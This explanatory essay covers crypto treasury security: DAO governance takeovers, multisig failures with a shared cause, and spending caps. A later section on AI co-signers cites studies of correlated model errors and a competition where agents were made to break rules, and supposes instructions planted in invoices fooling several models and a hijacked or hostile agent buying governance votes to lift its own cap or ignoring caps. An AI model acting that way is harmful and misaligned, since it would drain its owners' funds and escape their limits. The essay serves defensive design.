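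In September, somebody submitted a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, describes it as looking like an experiment with AI and blockchain governance, but its instructions changed who controlled the two applications' contracts. The applications had their own multisig, but Neutron's voters had authority over it, so a successful vote made the signers irrelevant. The published accounts contain no claim that an AI agent carried out the attack, despite the proposal's title.

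About 11 minutes before the vote closed, the attacker bought 31.6 million NTRN for $20,199 and staked them, which turned them into votes. The proposal was also on a shortened timetable, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). The active part of the attack lasted about 24 minutes.

The security firm GoPlus estimated that all the staked NTRN was worth about $113,000, while the vote controlled about $9.4 million, roughly 83 times as much. Valued at the price the attacker paid, the tokens the attacker bought were less than a fifth of that stake, which suggests that few other stakers opposed the proposal.

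The attacker drained $4.9 million from Astroport and $4.4 million from Drop, as Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports. Neutron's operators then paused the network. The attacker had already moved some of the money to Cosmos Hub, a larger network, and the companies that run its validators decided to halt that too. Toon's figures account for nearly all of the money:

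| Where the money ended up | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Trapped on Neutron | $5 million |
| Trapped on Cosmos Hub, in its token ATOM | $2.2 million |
| In transit through an exchange, due to be refunded | $0.3 million |
| On Ethereum, in the attacker's hands | $1.8 million |

The two halts kept about four fifths of the money from the attacker, who still got roughly 89 times what the votes had cost.

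Cosmos Hub was down for 24 hours and 48 minutes. When it restarted, its validators moved the attacker's ATOM to a multisig under their control, to be returned later. White puts the amount at about 1.73 million ATOM, but Antipov and Whale Alert both give about 1.23 million, which also fits Toon's dollar value. In effect, the validators reversed a confirmed payment, as Ethereum did in 2016 over a much larger sum. The outage also stopped everyone else's transactions on the Hub, although the Hub itself had no flaw.

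With a snapshot at the start of voting, the attacker's late purchase would have carried no votes. A more patient attacker could have bought the tokens before the snapshot, since $20,199 is a trivial sum to tie up for a week, but the tokens would then have been visible for longer. A stronger defence would have been to require the applications' own signers to approve any change of control as well, because an attacker couldn't buy their approval on an exchange.

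### Hifi Finance: another late vote

An attacker seems to have taken over Hifi Finance, a lending protocol, in a similar way a month later. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* cites the blockchain researcher Spreek, who said that the attacker won control of the DAO in a last-minute vote with the help of four transfers funded through the mixing service Tornado Cash. The attacker then created 25 million new governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral left the protocol.

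The Hifi account rests on one researcher's reading of the blockchain. EconoTimes doesn't report the price of the votes or whether a delay followed the ballot, so the case adds little to the evidence on timelocks. But as with Neutron, the votes came when opponents had almost no time to respond. Some voting contracts extend the vote if it reaches quorum late. An attacker can still buy votes, but the other holders then have time to vote.

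### Tornado Cash: the voters approved something else

In May 2023, an attacker took over Tornado Cash's governance without having to buy a majority of votes. The attacker submitted a proposal, claiming it used the same logic as one that holders of the project's token, TORN, had already approved. It contained an extra function that let the attacker remove the code later. After the holders voted in favour, the attacker replaced the approved code with a version that gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 for all the legitimate voters together.

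Voting lasted several days and was followed by a delay. Anyone could have compared the new proposal with the old one during that time, but the description gave people a reason not to. The delay also protected less than it appeared to, because holders had approved whatever code was at a certain address, and nothing checked that the code was still the same when the proposal took effect. A timelock that records a fingerprint of each request has the same gap if the fingerprint covers only the address and the instructions. To close it, the contract would also have to record a fingerprint of the code at that address and execute the request only if the code had not changed.

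The attacker had a permanent majority in the Tornado Cash DAO and could outvote any attempt at repair. The attacker took about 480,000 TORN, worth roughly $2 million at the time, from the vault where voters had locked their tokens, and then proposed giving control back. The proposal passed within days, and the holders recovered their DAO because the attacker chose to return it.

The money in the main mixing pools was safe throughout because nobody, including the attacker who won the vote, could upgrade those contracts. This protection did not depend on anyone noticing the attack, but it also meant that nobody could have fixed a bug in the pools.

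### Compound's Proposal 289: a takeover or a majority?

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound's voters for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, to put into an investment product the group had designed. Its leader was a trader known as Humpy. Dotan and colleagues had already described how he gained 35% of the voting power at Balancer, a trading platform, and used it to steer rewards to his own trading pool. The pool collected $1.8 million in Balancer's tokens but earned the platform only $17,000 in revenue.

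Balancer had tried to prevent this by requiring members to lock up their tokens to vote and giving more votes for longer locks, so that voters would have a reason to care about the platform's future. Humpy accepted the lock. When Balancer's other members changed the rules to stop him, he continued in a different pool.

An earlier version of the Compound request had failed, and a security adviser to Compound had warned other delegates about the group's intentions. Proposal 289 still passed on a Sunday, by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Opponents called it an attack on the treasury. Supporters replied that COMP holders had used the vote as intended, to earn a return on idle tokens. The proposal had won under the contracts' rules, so those rules could not settle the dispute.

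At about $48 per COMP, the votes in favour were worth some $33 million, more than the sum requested. But voters keep their tokens, so the group risked only a fall in the price. The proposal passed by 48,555 votes, so holders of another $2.3 million in COMP could have defeated it by voting against it.

The two-day timelock gave the two sides time to negotiate. Before the transfer could go ahead, Humpy agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for work on a scheme that would pay COMP holders a share of Compound's reserves. No money was lost, but the opponents couldn't cancel the transfer themselves and had to offer something in exchange. The talks probably worked because Humpy's side still held a lot of COMP and would have suffered if confidence in Compound had collapsed. An anonymous thief who planned to sell everything the same day would have had no reason to negotiate.

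The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Cost of control | Waiting period | Who could have intervened | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Fees on about $1 billion of flash loans | One day before the decisive votes, none after | Nobody, once the votes arrived | About $182 million |
| Tornado Cash, May 2023 | The tokens needed to make a proposal | Several days of voting, then a delay | Voters, if they had checked the code | Roughly $2 million |
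| Compound 289, July 2024 | The price risk on about $33 million of COMP | Two days after the vote | More voters, or the proposer | None; $24 million at stake |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | A shortened vote, with the drain minutes later | Validators, by halting two networks | $1.8 million of $9.3 million |
| Hifi Finance, October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About $1 million |

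### How few people decide

Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues measured how unevenly votes are spread in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026). They began with all 7,864 organisations listed by Tally and removed test projects, those without a usable traded token and those they could not match reliably to price data. This left 54 DAOs, 52 of them with data on individual delegates. On 5 October 2026, the largest delegate in the median DAO held about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98%. The two largest delegates together typically held at least half of the delegated votes.

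They also counted how many delegates, starting with the largest, it would take to reach each DAO's quorum. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where this count was possible (63%), the largest delegate alone could reach quorum. The share was nearly the same (14 of 23) among DAOs that had completed a proposal in the past year, so inactive projects don't explain the result.

The figure of about two thirds leaves out 11 DAOs whose quorum was larger than all the votes currently delegated. No proposal could pass in those DAOs until holders delegated more votes. Including them, one delegate could meet the quorum in 24 of 49 DAOs, or about half.

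Madhwal and colleagues stress that they found concentrated voting power, not capture. A delegate who can meet the quorum alone may still lose the vote, and may be a respected person whom thousands of holders chose. The data also cover addresses rather than people, so power is more concentrated than it looks if one person controls several addresses. The figures come from a single day, and the 54 DAOs are those left after many filters, so they may not represent DAOs in general.

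Low turnout can make a takeover cheaper. In the median DAO, recent votes drew only about 4.3% of all tokens. An attacker who buys tokens on the market has to beat only the people who vote, and the main opposition may come from one or two large delegates who are away at the time. A high valuation doesn't reliably mean that power is better spread. DAOs with more valuable tokens had more delegates, but Madhwal and colleagues found no clear link between value and concentration in the 28 DAOs they could test, though they could have missed a moderate link with so few.

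Turnout was already low in Dotan and colleagues' 2023 study of four large platforms. An average vote drew 3.7% of circulating tokens at Aave, 6.4% at the exchange Uniswap and 11.2% at Compound. The 2026 study uses total supply instead, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether turnout has changed. Fewer people voted when network fees were high, which gives an attacker a reason to wait until fees are high. At least 61% of proposals on each platform passed with more than 99% of the votes cast.

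Dotan and colleagues also found people who held Aave's token only long enough to make a proposal and vote on it. Some of their proposals harmed the platform, and the community later reversed them. At the time, Aave had a ten-member committee, called the guardian, that could cancel any proposal if six members agreed, but it let these through, and nobody recognised them as harmful until later.

### Why a higher quorum is not enough

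A DAO that fears a cheap takeover could raise its quorum, but then everyone needs more tokens to pass a proposal, not just an attacker. If the quorum is unreachable, as it is in the 11 DAOs, even an honest majority can't pass a repair.

In October 2026, members of Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion, wanted to vote on shutting it down, but the quorum was 3 billion of its SPELL tokens. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the project cut the quorum to 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000, and the proposal passed on the second attempt. Only two wallets voted on the shutdown proposal, according to White in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks years ago*.

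In June, a vote with similarly low turnout had given "stewardship" of Abracadabra to a new group that promised to revive it. White reports that treasury wallets sold around $500,000 of the project's stablecoin within days, and that in July wallets under Abracadabra's control moved about $8.3 million in assets without explanation. The DAO had hardly any voters left, and it isn't clear that anyone broke its rules.

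Adjusting the quorum can't make a project in this state safe, because a stranger can buy enough votes to meet any quorum that the remaining members could reach. It would be safer to remove the voters' power over other people's money while enough members remain to approve the change, or to tell users plainly to withdraw. Neutron's users had three months between the start of maintenance mode and the attack.

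### Who can object to a vote

After a takeover, ordinary voters can't stop a proposal during the delay, because an attacker who has a majority will usually still have it and can vote down any attempt to cancel. Some other group needs the power to object. Aave gives it to a committee, and Lido gives it to its stakers. On Cosmos Hub, the validators had it, but they had to stop the whole network to use it.

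These arrangements give a small group, or a second group, power over a legitimate majority. People who regard Proposal 289 as an ordinary vote would object to a committee that could have cancelled it. A narrower power would partly meet this objection, such as letting a guardian postpone a proposal by a week and publish the reasons for the delay, but not block it for good. This would have exposed the Neutron proposal but might not have stopped it, since a week's delay helps little if nobody comes back to vote.

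The same weakness affects the limits that a DAO places on an AI agent. If token holders can vote to raise the agent's spending cap or add names to its allowlist, anyone who buys enough votes can too, including the agent. The agent in the running example may spend $100,000 a day, so if its allowlist let it trade on an exchange, it could have paid for the Neutron vote almost five times over before reaching its daily limit. Barring the agent from buying, holding or borrowing the DAO's own token would close the most direct route, but whoever controls a hijacked agent could still buy the votes with other money.

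## When do several signatures protect no better than one?

The Neutron attacker bought votes on an exchange, but someone attacking a multisig has to steal the signers' keys or trick them into signing. A quorum of m makes this hard only if the attacker has to succeed m separate times. In several of the largest thefts from wallets with quorums, the attacker had to succeed only once, against something the signers had in common.

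### What a shared failure does to the arithmetic

Suppose each of n signers has a probability p of being compromised in a given year, and one signer's bad luck makes no difference to the others. The chance that a thief gets at least m signatures is

P = the sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k signers out of n. For a 3-of-5 wallet with p = 5%, exactly three signers fall with probability 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%, and the chances of losing four or five add another 0.003%. The total is about 0.12%, or 43 times lower than for a single key.

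Now add a probability c that one fault reaches all five signers together. The wallet's total risk becomes

c + (1 − c) × P

With c = 1%, that is about 1.1%, nearly ten times higher than before. The table applies the same assumptions to other wallets.

| Wallet | Risk if signers fail independently | Risk with a 1% shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
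| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |
| 100-of-150 | Less than 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1.00% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7 makes independent theft almost 200 times less likely, but it lowers the total risk only from 1.11% to 1.00%, because adding signers cannot reduce the total below c, the probability of a shared fault. Halving c to 0.5% would lower the total risk much further, to about 0.6% for the 3-of-5 wallet.

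The 5% and the 1% are illustrations, since nobody has good figures for how often each kind of failure happens. Without such figures, an owner can still ask what single event would give a thief m signatures. A low threshold makes such an event easier to find. At the trading platform Drift, any two of five council members could act, and the bridge behind the staking project KelpDAO relied on a single verifier, so it had no quorum.

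### Ronin: one company held most of the quorum

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, nine validators guarded the bridge that held players' money, and any five could approve a withdrawal. An attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, worth about $540 million at the time. No one noticed the theft for six days, until a user's large withdrawal failed.

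Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so a break-in at one company gave the attacker four signatures. The fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a nominally separate organisation. In November 2021, when heavy traffic overloaded the network, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it three months later.

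The same illustrative 5% shows how much each of these arrangements weakened the wallet. With nine independent signers, a thief would have about a 0.003% chance of getting five signatures. If a break-in at the company exposes four of the keys at once, the thief needs only one of the other five, and the risk rises to about 1.1%. If the company can also sign for the DAO, that break-in alone is enough, and the risk is 5%, the same as for a wallet with one key.

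After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine. An attacker who broke into the company again would have needed signatures from four of the five outside validators as well, but the bridge would have stopped working if any two validators had lost their keys. Withdrawing the DAO's old permission would have forced the attacker to find a fifth key elsewhere without making the bridge more vulnerable to lost keys. A public list of validators would have shown the DAO as a separate signer, so finding the problem required checking who could produce each signature.

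### Bybit: separate keys and one altered screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in ether in February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then. It kept the money in a multisig made with Safe, the most widely used multisig software on Ethereum. Without stealing the signers' keys, the thieves got them to approve a transaction they believed was a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets.

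The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website where Bybit prepared and reviewed transactions. The altered page showed the signers the expected transfer but sent their signing devices a different request, which replaced the code that controlled the wallet. Once enough of them had signed, the attackers controlled the wallet and emptied it. The change targeted Bybit, so Safe's other customers had little chance of spotting it first. The attackers removed it within minutes of the theft, which the FBI attributed to North Korea.

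This was blind signing. The signers used hardware wallets, small devices that keep a private key away from the computer. These devices protect the key well, but for a complicated transaction they often displayed only a string of code or a fingerprint that few people could interpret. The signers therefore relied on the web page to see what they were approving. Any additional signers would have relied on the same page, so a 10-of-15 wallet would have had the same weakness as Bybit's.

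A signer who decoded the request with a different program, on a computer that did not use Safe's website, could have seen that it was not a transfer. One such signer would have been enough if the wallet required that person's signature. Treating upgrades separately from payments, with a 48-hour delay on any change to the wallet's own code, would also have helped. The attackers would still have obtained the signatures through the altered page, but Bybit would have had two days to notice before they could take the money.

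### Chainflip: 150 machines running the same library

Chainflip lets people exchange coins on different blockchains. Its validators jointly control the vaults that hold those coins, using a threshold signature. According to White, 100 of the 150 validators must sign, and the network replaces the key every three days. If each validator independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker would typically hold seven or eight key shares and need more than 90 others.

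On 21 November 2026, an attacker took about $12.6 million from Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, nearly everything in them. The payments carried valid signatures from the vaults' own keys, although the network had never asked its validators to sign them. White wrote an entry on the theft before the company published its findings, and could not explain how anyone had obtained the key.

Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days after the theft, gives a preliminary account of the cause, with some steps still unconfirmed. The attacker registered as a new validator with the minimum stake. The account never joined the group that signs, but existing validators accept connections from newcomers because candidates must communicate with them before joining. The attacker appears to have used those connections to exploit a flaw in a third-party networking library that the validators'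 software relied on, gaining control of validators' machines and the key shares stored on them.

If the account is right, the threshold of 100 did little to stop the theft because the machines all had the same weakness. Replacing the key every three days protects against a thief who collects shares slowly, one validator at a time. It didn't help here because fewer than 20 hours passed between the attacker's first connection and the first theft.

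Running more than one kind of validator software would have addressed the cause directly. With 150 validators and a threshold of 100, two independently written programs would have been enough, provided that neither ran on more than 99 machines and they did not both use the faulty library. An attacker who could break only one program would then have controlled too few validators to sign. Another defence would have been to keep each key share on a separate device that accepts no connections from strangers and signs only payments the network has approved. A device that signs whatever its host computer sends would stop an attacker from copying the share, but not from using it.

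The response also showed that making a new key does not cancel the old one. An automatic monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft, but it was still on trial and had raised false alarms, so it wasn't set up to alert anyone. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after that warning. A team member raised the alarm at 07:41 UTC, and the validators had new keys by 08:22. Yet Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, whose pseudonymous author works mainly from the company's report, says the last 10.48 bitcoin, about 8% of the bitcoin stolen, left at 11:24. The key a Bitcoin address was created with always controls the coins there, so they stay exposed until someone moves them to a new address.

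Onchain Diary seems too harsh in calling the ignored warning the most expensive part of the incident. By its own timeline, about an hour passed between the first responder coming online and the change of the Ethereum vault's key taking effect. At that pace, someone who had started work at the first warning would still have finished well after the vault was empty, though they might have saved the last 10 bitcoin.

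### When the signers share their cryptography

Signers can work for different companies and use different machines and software, but still rely on the same mathematical method. A flaw in that method affects all of them.

THORChain, another network for exchanging coins across blockchains, lost about $10 million this way in May 2026. In its report on the theft, THORChain blames a cryptographic attack on the process validators use to sign together. The attacker combined three individually minor weaknesses that had been in the code since the network adopted the GG20 signing method. The theft affected only one of the network's vaults.

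According to THORChain, its developers already planned to replace GG20. They had hired a specialist firm in November 2025 to adapt a newer method, expected in the first half of 2026, and kept GG20 running in the meantime. THORChain used a different signature scheme for some blockchains, including Solana, and the attack did not expose those. This is better evidence for diversity than most incidents provide, because the same attacker targeted a network that used both schemes. But it is only one case, and the attacker may not have looked for a flaw in the other scheme.

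Signers can also share a fault that locks up their money. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (Trail of Bits, 2024) reports that several implementations let one dishonest participant secretly raise the number of shares needed to use a key. All participants contribute to the polynomial that defines the key, and these programs did not check that each contribution had the agreed degree. A group that believed any 100 of its members could sign might therefore find that no combination of members could. Trail of Bits, a security firm, first noticed the flaw while reviewing Chainflip's code in 2023, but Chainflip has given an unrelated cause for the 2026 theft.

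The most far-reaching warning of this kind came on 6 December 2026 and concerned BN254, an elliptic curve. In elliptic-curve cryptography, each public key is a point on the curve calculated from a private key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but calculating the private key from the public key is supposed to be impossible in practice. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes researchers at the Ethereum Foundation as saying that people should now treat BN254 as insecure, even against attackers without quantum computers. The researchers named no attack and, as White notes, did not explain the weakness or what it would cost to exploit.

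The warning was mainly about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as having made a deposit, without revealing anything else. Tornado Cash relies on such proofs to release money, and estimates of its holdings ranged from $444 million to $491 million. Justin Drake, one of the researchers, thought a single forged proof might drain it. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's main contracts. This protected the money in them during the governance takeover of 2023, but it now prevents a repair. The foundation told users to withdraw calmly over the following weeks.

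Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considers ordinary wallets and the Ethereum blockchain safe. These wallets use a different curve, and so does a standard multisig on Ethereum, because its contract counts separate ordinary signatures.

Some quorums do use BN254, because Ethereum has built-in functions that make it cheap to check many signatures there at once. Newton Protocol's *BLS Attestation Protocol* describes one. Each operator signs the same message, and a coordinator adds the signatures σ₁, σ₂ and so on into a single signature σ. The contract adds up the operators' public keys in the same way to get one combined key, K, and then makes a single check:

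e(σ, G) = e(H, K)

Here G is a fixed point on the curve, H is the message turned into a point, and e is a pairing, a function that lets the contract compare the two sides without access to any private key. The check succeeds only if the holders of all the keys in K signed. The operators who signed must also hold a large enough share of the total stake.

This saves a lot of computing, but it gives every operator the same point of failure. If attackers could derive private keys from public keys on BN254, they could forge the combined signature, and adding operators would not help because the contract would still make just one check. This is an inference from how such quorums work, since no account of the warning states that they are affected. It might be wrong if the weakness depends on something particular to zero-knowledge proofs. But the foundation's advice was about the whole curve, so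 an owner who relies on such a quorum has good reason to ask the operator whether it is affected.

Newton Protocol offers this quorum as a guard for AI agents' wallets. When an agent asks to make a payment, the operators check it against the owner's policy, such as a maximum spend per hour, and the wallet pays only if it receives their joint signature. A forged joint signature could therefore make a payment look approved when the operators had never seen it. Newton's contracts also check individual operators' signatures on the data behind each decision. These signatures use the same curve as ordinary wallets and may provide a second barrier, but they confirm where the data came from, not that the quorum approved the payment.

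Some systems can change curves. EigenLayer, which lets other projects hire operators who have staked ether, accepts both BN254 keys and the ordinary kind. EigenCloud's *Architecture* describes a built-in way to replace keys and a design that allows other curves, such as BLS12-381, to be added. BLS12-381 may not be a lasting solution, because Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, said state-backed attackers might be able to break it, as EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports. Ethereum's own validators also sign with BLS12-381, so the votes that make every payment final depend on it. Ethereum has not yet chosen a successor or set a deadline for switching.

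### What signing guidance asks for, and whether it works

Guidance for signers changed considerably after the Bybit theft. Advice from wallet makers and the Security Alliance, a non-profit that helps projects respond to thefts, now has three main parts.

- Signers should come from different organisations, so that one break-in or one dishonest employer can't supply a quorum.
- Each signer should use a hardware wallet and, for large sums, a computer reserved for signing.
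- Before signing, each signer should decode the transaction with a tool that doesn't depend on the website that prepared it.

Last, the signer copies the raw request to another computer, where a separate program shows the recipient, the amount and the type of action, and calculates the request's fingerprint. The signer compares this fingerprint with the one on the hardware wallet's screen. If they match, the device is about to sign the same request that the program decoded. A mismatch means that something between the website and the device has changed the request.

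Most of the evidence for this advice is indirect. The advice would have addressed the known causes of the Ronin and Bybit thefts, but almost any advice written after a theft can be made to fit it. No published trials seem to compare teams that decode transactions independently with teams that don't, and the news rarely covers signers who refuse bad requests.

The theft from Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, shows how the advice can fail when people follow only part of it. In October 2024 the protocol lost about $50 million from contracts controlled by an 11-member multisig that needed three signatures. The developers who signed were in different places, used hardware wallets and ran each transaction through a simulator first. The simulations looked normal, but malware on at least three of their computers was showing them a harmless transaction while their hardware wallets received a different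 one. The signers had a second tool, but they viewed its results on the same infected computers, so the check was not independent. All three had worked on the same project, and the attackers had reached them through a file that one colleague could pass to another.

A better display on the hardware wallet would remove some of this work. Under ERC-7730, a proposed Ethereum standard that began at the wallet maker Ledger, a contract's developers publish a description that lets the device show a request in plain words, such as "send 200,000 USDC to this address". The signer then has to trust whoever wrote and distributed the description. If every signer's device uses the same wrong description, all of them can again be misled at once, though this is probably harder to bring about than an altered web page.

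If three people at the DAO in the running example each spend five minutes decoding a payment, that payment takes 15 minutes of work. That is very little for an upgrade that controls $5 million, but 2,000 agent payments a day would take 500 hours of work a day, so it makes sense to consider giving some of it to software.

### Can AI models serve as co-signers?

An AI co-signer could decode every request and compare it with invoices and past payments, at any hour and without getting tired. A DAO might give keys to models from three different companies, on the assumption that they will make different mistakes.

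Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg measured how often models make the same errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards of test results and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

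The quorum formula can't use the 60% figure directly, because a co-signer can only approve or refuse, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The formula depends instead on how often the second model misses a bad payment that the first has missed. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad payments. If they fail independently, 1% of bad payments get past both. If the second misses half of the payments that the first missed, 5% get past both, so adding the second reviewer halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth.

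*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, uses a measure that fits this problem better. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

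Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of bad payments would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. The two reviewers who miss 5% together agree on 90%, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. κ is zero when the reviewers fail independently and one when the second adds nothing. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' ability. A co-signer similar to the paying agent might therefore approve its requests too readily.

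Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither tested payment approval, so their figures are a poor guide to how often two current models would miss the same fraudulent invoice. The trend in both studies suggests that newer models may make such shared misses more common. An owner can measure the rate for the proposed co-signers by giving them a few hundred payments already known to be good or bad and counting the bad ones that they all miss.

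Attackers are a harder problem than ordinary mistakes, because they will look for text that fools every model at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks that worked against one model often worked against others, and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. If the paying agent and three co-signers all read the same invoice, one set of instructions planted in it may be enough to get all four approvals.

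The co-signers would be more independent if they saw different things. One might see only the decoded transaction and the DAO's register of contracts, not the invoice or the agent's explanation. A planted instruction can't reach a model that doesn't read the document containing it. What each co-signer sees matters more than which company made its model. For simple checks, such as whether the recipient is on the register, an ordinary program can replace the language model.

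A second copy of the same model shouldn't count as another signer against a hostile agent. If training gave the first copy an aim that its owner would reject, the second copy has it too. Models from different companies are a better choice, although similar training methods could give them similar faults.

It also matters whether the model's approval counts toward the threshold or is required in addition to it. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of fooling each human signer, independently of the others. Against a 3-of-5 wallet with five human signers, it succeeds with a probability of about 0.12%. If two of the five keys instead belong to copies of one model, and the attacker has a 10% chance of fooling both copies together, the probability rises to about 1.4%, roughly twelve times as high, because an attacker who fools the copies needs only one of the three remaining people. If the DAO instead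 keeps all five human signers and also requires the model's approval, the attacker has to fool three people and the model. The probability then falls to about 0.012%, provided the model's failures are independent of theirs.

An AI veto is therefore much safer than an AI vote that replaces a person's. The model can wrongly block honest payments, though, so someone needs the power to overrule it. The benefit also depends on people staying as careful as before. Many already approve agents' requests by habit, and knowing that a model has checked a payment gives them another reason to. In this example, the veto's advantage disappears if each person's chance of being fooled rises from 5% to about 11%.

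## How much can a spending limit save?

Unlike delays and quorums, a spending limit caps losses even when nobody recognises a bad payment. The owner assumes some bad payments will get through and decides in advance how much they can cost.

### Four kinds of cap and three places to put them

The DAO in the running example caps its agent at $50,000 per payment and $100,000 per day. It could also cap the total paid to any one recipient or the total paid out in any one asset. Each kind of cap has a gap when used alone.

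| Cap | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | The size of one transfer | Any number of smaller transfers |
| Per period | The total in an hour, day or month | Spending the whole allowance in the first second |
| Per recipient | The total sent to one address | Payments to new addresses, which cost nothing to create |
| Per asset | The total that leaves in one token | A separate allowance for every other token |

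A cap in the agent's instructions is the easiest kind to set and the weakest. A mistaken agent may add up its earlier payments wrongly, a hijacked agent has newer instructions from its attacker, and a hostile agent may ignore the cap. If the agent holds the private key, its signature is valid in all three cases, and the network does not check payments against the cap.

A signing service can enforce the cap instead. Fireblocks, a company that manages keys for businesses, never gives the agent a private key. The agent asks for a signature on each payment, and Fireblocks refuses if the payment breaks the owner's rules. According to its manual, the agent's own software contains no cap. The software can check that the account holds enough money, but if there is enough, the agent will pay whatever the seller asks unless a rule at Fireblocks stops it.

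The third place to enforce a cap is the contract that holds the money, which can reject a payment over the cap even if the signature is valid. Anyone can look up the cap, and a thief who breaks into the signing company can't get around it. But a contract usually counts only what leaves through it on its own blockchain, so an agent with wallets on three networks gets three daily allowances. A signing service that handles all three can count their spending together.

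Neither of these works if the agent or an attacker can change the cap or reach the money another way. The thieves at Drift removed the withdrawal limits before they took the money.

### The most a capped agent can lose

The largest possible loss is

cap per period × periods touched × wallets reached

The second factor is the number of periods in which the agent could still pay, from its first bad payment until the owner revokes its access. The third is the number of wallets that the same fault affects.

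Suppose a company has ten agents, each with its own wallet and a spending cap of $5,000 a day that resets at midnight. One fault affects all ten, and the company stops them after 26 hours. If the fault starts at 11 pm on Monday, it lasts until 1 am on Wednesday, so each agent can spend three days' allowance. The company can lose up to $5,000 × 3 × 10 = $150,000. If the fault started at 10 am on Monday instead, it would span only two days, and the company could lose at most $100,000. The company should plan for the higher figure, since an attacker or a hostile agent may be able to choose when to start.

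If the agents run for a time D and a cap resets by the clock every T, they can spend up to D/T allowances, rounded up, plus one. A rolling cap, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, removes the extra allowance. The table shows how this and other changes affect the ten agents.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap, reset at midnight, stopped after 26 hours | $5,000 × 3 × 10 | $150,000 |
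| The same, but stopped after one hour | $5,000 × 2 × 10 | $100,000 |
| Rolling 24-hour cap, stopped after 26 hours | $5,000 × 2 × 10 | $100,000 |
| Daily cap, plus a joint cap of $20,000 a day for all ten | $20,000 × 3 | $60,000 |
| Hourly cap of $208, stopped after 26 hours | $208 × 27 × 10 | About $56,000 |

Under a daily cap, stopping the agents 25 hours sooner reduces the worst-case loss by only a third, because an agent can spend one allowance just before midnight and another just after. Stopping them quickly helps much more under the hourly cap, where the company could lose at most $4,160 if it stopped them within an hour. But an agent that can spend only $208 an hour can't pay an ordinary $1,000 invoice.

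A wallet's balance also limits how much an agent can spend. Fireblocks recommends keeping each agent's balance near its working budget and topping it up on a schedule. If each of the ten wallets held $8,000, the total loss could not exceed $80,000 unless an automatic top-up refilled them during the theft.

The number of wallets is the hardest factor to estimate. Separate accounts and credentials stop a thief who has compromised one agent from spending another's money, but they don't help if all the agents read the same supplier's invoices and follow the same planted instruction.

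In June 2026, a single flaw affected thousands of customers of Gnosis Pay, a debit card that spends from each customer's own Safe wallet. Their wallets used two add-on contracts, or modules. According to *Second Gnosis Ecosystem Hack in Days Targets Gnosis Pay*, the Roles Module set spending limits and permitted assets, while the Delay Module made transactions wait three minutes. The flaw made both modules accept forged approvals. Youngman writes in *Post-Mortem*, the company's account, that attackers took about $1.5 million and left another $300,000 inaccessible. The $1.8 million was spread across 5,281 wallets, an average of about $340 each. Gnosis repaid its customers.

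The modules were meant to make these wallets safer, but their code had contained the flaw since October 2023. A cap on card spending offers little protection against someone who can pass as the wallet's owner, so the small balances probably did more than the caps to keep the loss per customer low. Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) says that Safe's own contracts were unaffected and that only accounts with certain versions of the modules were at risk.

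### The cap that held at Ronin

After the 2022 theft, Ronin reopened its bridge with limits on withdrawals. Small withdrawals needed signatures from 70% of validators, and those of $1 million or more needed 90%. Withdrawals of $10 million or more also needed a human review, which took seven days. Ronin limited withdrawals below $10 million to a total of $50 million a day. It later replaced the dollar amounts with separate, much lower limits for each token.

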